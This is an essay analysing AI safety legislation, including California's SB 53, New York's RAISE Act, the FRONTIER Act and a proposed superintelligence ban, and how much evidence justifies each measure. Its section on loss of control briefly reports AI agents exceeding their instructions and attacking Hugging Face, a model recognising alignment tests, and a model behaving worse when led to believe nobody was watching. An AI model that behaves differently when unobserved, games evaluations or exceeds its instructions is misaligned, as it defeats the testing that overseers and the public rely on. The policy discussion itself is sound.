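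Justifying SB 53 requires little prior evidence of danger, because much of the law's purpose is to produce that evidence. It covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It protects employees who report such dangers. The law adds little burden for companies such as Anthropic, whose compliance framework mostly reflects practices it had followed for years.

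Effectiveness is the harder condition for SB 53 to meet. The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, which is easy if the framework commits it to little. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and warned that the threshold of 10^26 training operations might miss some powerful models. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, which makes the law easier to revise, but only the legislature can adopt them.

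The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to drop this ban, and the final law is close to California's. Without its own law, New York could still have read the reports that developers publish for California, so it has to justify only what its law adds, mainly the 72-hour deadline and a state office to oversee developers. Both could be useful in an emergency, but they are a modest benefit for a second set of rules.

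SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits make disclosure more believable, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows that an outsider can find things the public version leaves out. But few organizations can do this work, and Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. Starting the audits in 2028 gives auditors time to train, which is sensible unless AI becomes dangerous before then.

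### SB 1047 and the demand for surgical rules

California had tried to go further in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut these models down, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Anthropic asked legislators to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain of this. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

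Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic used the demand for surgical rules against a bill that was already surgical. He is right that its scope was narrow, since it would have bound only a handful of companies, but its requirements were less precise. A court would have had to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk without an agreed way to test for one. In a footnote to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says he had mixed feelings about the bill because a law written ahead of time might require the wrong things and be hard to change.

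Legislators can't fully satisfy both of these concerns. Opponents can call a bill rigid if it lists exact tests and vague if it asks for reasonable care. The demand for surgical rules can therefore defeat almost any bill unless the critics making that demand also say what wording they would accept. Mowshowitz agrees that rules should be as surgical as possible "provided you still do enough to get the job done", and that very costly rules need better evidence and broader consensus.

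### The power to block a model

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that a qualified third party test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. Axios reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

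The framework that Anthropic published with the essay is more tentative. It describes several ways to block or deter dangerous models, and suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter one. In one version, a government agency could act only if:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
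- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use. Legislators could require it to go to court for these remedies, forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk, and guarantee developers a quick appeal. These limits would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, which matters after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

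They would also make the evaluators very powerful. If an evaluator wrongly found no significant risk, an agency limited in this way could do nothing about it. The framework raises the concern that companies will look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan couldn't block a release. It also finds that most of what the plan needs doesn't exist yet, including the institutions that would assess models. These gaps are a more serious problem for Anthropic's plan, because a bad assessment does more damage when it can stop a product or clear a dangerous one.

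### Did the evidence change for all four risks?

In January, Amodei wrote that much stronger rules would require evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail to write rules that might work. Five months later he wrote that "the risks are clearly here", relying chiefly on Claude Mythos Preview, which he thought proved that AI models had become tools of national strategic consequence. That evidence is about cyberattacks, so it doesn't automatically support a power to block models for the other three reasons.

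For cyberattacks, both requirements seem to be met. Mythos Preview existed, and people could observe what it did. Testers can measure whether a model finds and exploits software flaws. The least-burden condition is less clearly met, because early access to a model might let defenders fix many of the flaws without a ban on its release. The government's voluntary review already allows for something like this, so supporters of a blocking power have to explain when early access would not be enough. One answer is that some flaws take longer to fix than any reasonable delay.

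The June essay says only that the risks from biological weapons "may soon follow". In a passage of the January essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says Anthropic introduced its classifiers in mid-2025, when tests showed that its models were approaching the level where they might pose a risk. He already knew this when he recommended starting with transparency, so it can't explain why he changed his mind. A blocking power may still be justified for biological weapons. Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage in biology and that a catastrophe could be much worse, so a lower probability is enough to justify the same burden. But that is an argument about proportion, and he hadn't met his own requirement of imminent danger.

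The evidence for loss of control improved after he wrote. In June he thought serious risks of this kind "may not be far behind", and in July AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and the British government's tests reached real people. These incidents are good evidence that agents can exceed their instructions, but weaker evidence that testing a model before release would prevent a disaster. Amodei wrote in January that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognized some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. A dangerous model might therefore pass such tests.

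The case for blocking models because they can automate research is the weakest. Such a model is dangerous only if it leads to a more dangerous one, and the same ability could speed up research on safety. Amodei cites early internal data from Anthropic on AI that helps build AI. The data may show that development is accelerating, but an official could not use it to decide which model to block.

So in June only one of the four risks clearly met the January standard. Amodei could reply that once testers have access to a model, it makes sense to test for all four because each extra test costs little. That is a good reason to test for all four, but it doesn't justify giving officials the same power to block a model over each risk.

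### The Frontier Act

Six weeks after Amodei's proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) proposed a similar power. The bill would place more duties on larger companies. Any frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit of whether they followed it. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to hire a licensed organization to judge whether their safety measures were good enough.

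Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. This would write the fourth condition into law, but the bill doesn't specify whose probabilities to use. One assessor might put the chance of disaster at 0.1% and approve a model that another, who put it at 5%, would reject. Because each developer chooses its own assessor, it has a reason to look for one who thinks disaster is unlikely. The government could revoke a careless assessor's license, though perhaps only after the assessor had approved a dangerous model.

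The bill's strongest power lets the commerce secretary issue an emergency order against an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover a model's internal use as well as its release, which matters because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was internal. The definition is looser than the term suggests, because it requires a "present or impending" risk that is foreseeable and material but sets no minimum probability of harm.

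Several limits make a mistaken order less costly:

- A provisional order lasts at most 45 days.
- A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it takes a new finding based on current facts.
- If the developer asks for a hearing, the secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- The secretary must withdraw any part of an order that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk.

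The last of these is a version of the least-burden condition. The bill would also stop any other official, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this process. But the secretary's own department would run the hearing. Courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company could lose six weeks before a judge considered whether the order was lawful.

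The rest of the bill is harder to correct, partly because it has no expiry date. Officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator trying to expand its reach, but it could let dangerous models escape the law as training becomes more efficient. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, so if Congress chose badly, no state could try something else. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports a three-year limit on this restriction, but the July text contains none.

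Lori Trahan, one of the bill's authors, is now rewriting it. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps build AI. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes.

Opponents in Washington argue that less burdensome means already exist. Roll Call quotes Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, saying that the companies "can self-police", and President Trump saying that the government already has tremendous criminal and regulatory power over them. Existing powers are a stronger alternative than self-policing, and supporters of a new law should have to say what those powers fail to cover. Criminal law, for instance, mostly punishes an attack after it has happened, and whom it should punish is unclear when an AI agent attacks without anyone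 intending it.

Congress had other options that autumn. According to Roll Call, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models, while the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Opponents blocked a bill for an AI Safety Board in September.

### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's ban would be the most coercive of these measures. It would cover AI that matches human cognitive performance and any system that could dominate humans, according to the summary WLRN quotes. Reason magazine reports that the bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits and would pause advanced AI development.

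The bill's wording could easily make it too broad or too narrow. AI models already surpass nearly everyone at proving theorems, so the bill's reach depends on whether a model must match people at one mental task, most or all. A broad reading could ban products that millions of people use safely, and a narrow one might not apply until it was too late.

A ban on superintelligence may meet the least-burden condition if nobody can control a superintelligent system and no test can show in advance that one is safe, because audits and short delays would not help in that case. But experts dispute both claims. The ban is also meant to be permanent, even though research could eventually make such systems controllable. A ban that ended once developers met a published standard of control would need less evidence to justify it. The temporary pause is easier to defend for the same reason, though it would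 still be far more burdensome than audits.

### Evidence that arrives too late

All of this assumes that legislators can wait for evidence. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s also called for more evidence, which helped them delay regulation. Casper and his coauthors want the first AI laws to produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such laws.

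The warnings in their historical cases were right, but warnings can also be wrong. From 1977, American law required a cancer warning on products containing the sweetener saccharin because it had caused tumors in rats. Later research found that the mechanism didn't apply to people, and Congress repealed the requirement in 2000. The mistaken label did little harm and a ban would have done more, so the example supports starting with disclosure.

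On that point Amodei agrees with Casper and his co-authors. Their objection applies more strongly to the next requirement of his January standard, that the danger be imminent, because a legislature that waits for imminent danger will probably act too late. Amodei wrote in June that Congress can take several years to act, and that even the early policies then under discussion were at least a year behind the technology.

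A law's requirements can also take effect long after it passes. If the July version of the Frontier Act became law in January 2027, officials would have until about July 2027 to write the rules for licensing assessors. The largest developers would have a year from the first license to hire an assessor, so outside assessments might not begin until mid-2028. Only the emergency power would be available immediately.

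Legislators can reduce the problem by using one standard for creating a power and another for using it. A credible danger may be enough to hire testers, write procedures and give a court or an official authority to act, but stopping a particular model should require evidence about that model. Most countries prepare for epidemics this way, passing quarantine laws long before anyone knows which disease they will be used against.

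### Laws that wait for a trigger

A legislature can take this idea further by using a trigger. It passes a strict rule now, but the rule takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a test showing that a model can help beginners make a biological weapon. Sceptics who are confident that no model will ever do this have little reason to object, since they expect the rule never to take effect.

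In the earlier example, a law costs $20 billion and averts $1 trillion in losses if the danger is real, so it is worth passing when the probability of danger is above 2%. Suppose the law instead takes effect only when triggered by a test that catches 60% of real dangers and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger. It is then worth passing above about 0.34%, because it usually costs nothing if there is no danger. But the test misses 40% of real dangers, so the permanent law becomes the better choice once the probability exceeds about 4.4%. A trigger therefore suits people who think the danger unlikely, but gives those who think it likely less protection than they would get from the permanent law.

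The calculation assumes that the rule works just as well if it starts late. That may be nearly true for cyberattacks, because a model can show a dangerous ability in a test before anybody misuses it. But it may be badly wrong for loss of control, since a model that recognizes the test might not trigger the rule, and the first clear sign of danger could be the disaster itself. Developers would also have a reason to avoid running a test that might stop their work, so outsiders would have to run it. The legislature might also choose the wrong test, as Anthropic sometimes did in its own safety rules. An agency that could update the test each year would help, but sceptics would then have to trust it not to quietly weaken the test.

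As a simpler safeguard, Frazier recommends that AI laws include sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, and that they fund data collection on whether the law works. He criticizes many state laws for doing neither. The best reason to demand a stronger justification for mandates is that they are hard to repeal, and a sunset clause directly addresses that problem.

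Sunset clauses can end useful laws, because a legislature that struggles to repeal a useless law may also struggle to renew a useful one. A federal program that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorists lapsed in July 2023, although nobody had shown that the plants were safe. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the Senate didn't pass the extension in time.

Data on how a law has worked matter as much as its expiry date. Without them, legislators deciding whether to renew the law will repeat the arguments they had when they passed it. A useful review would count the incidents that developers reported, the dangerous abilities that testers found and the false alarms that delayed harmless models. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about whether a rule against rare catastrophes works, so legislators might renew the duty to test and report for longer periods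 and put the shortest expiry dates on the powers that can stop a company's work.

Frazier would also limit government intervention to "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". This standard is reasonable for faults that a company can repair, but it would keep the government from acting on engineered epidemics until one had happened.
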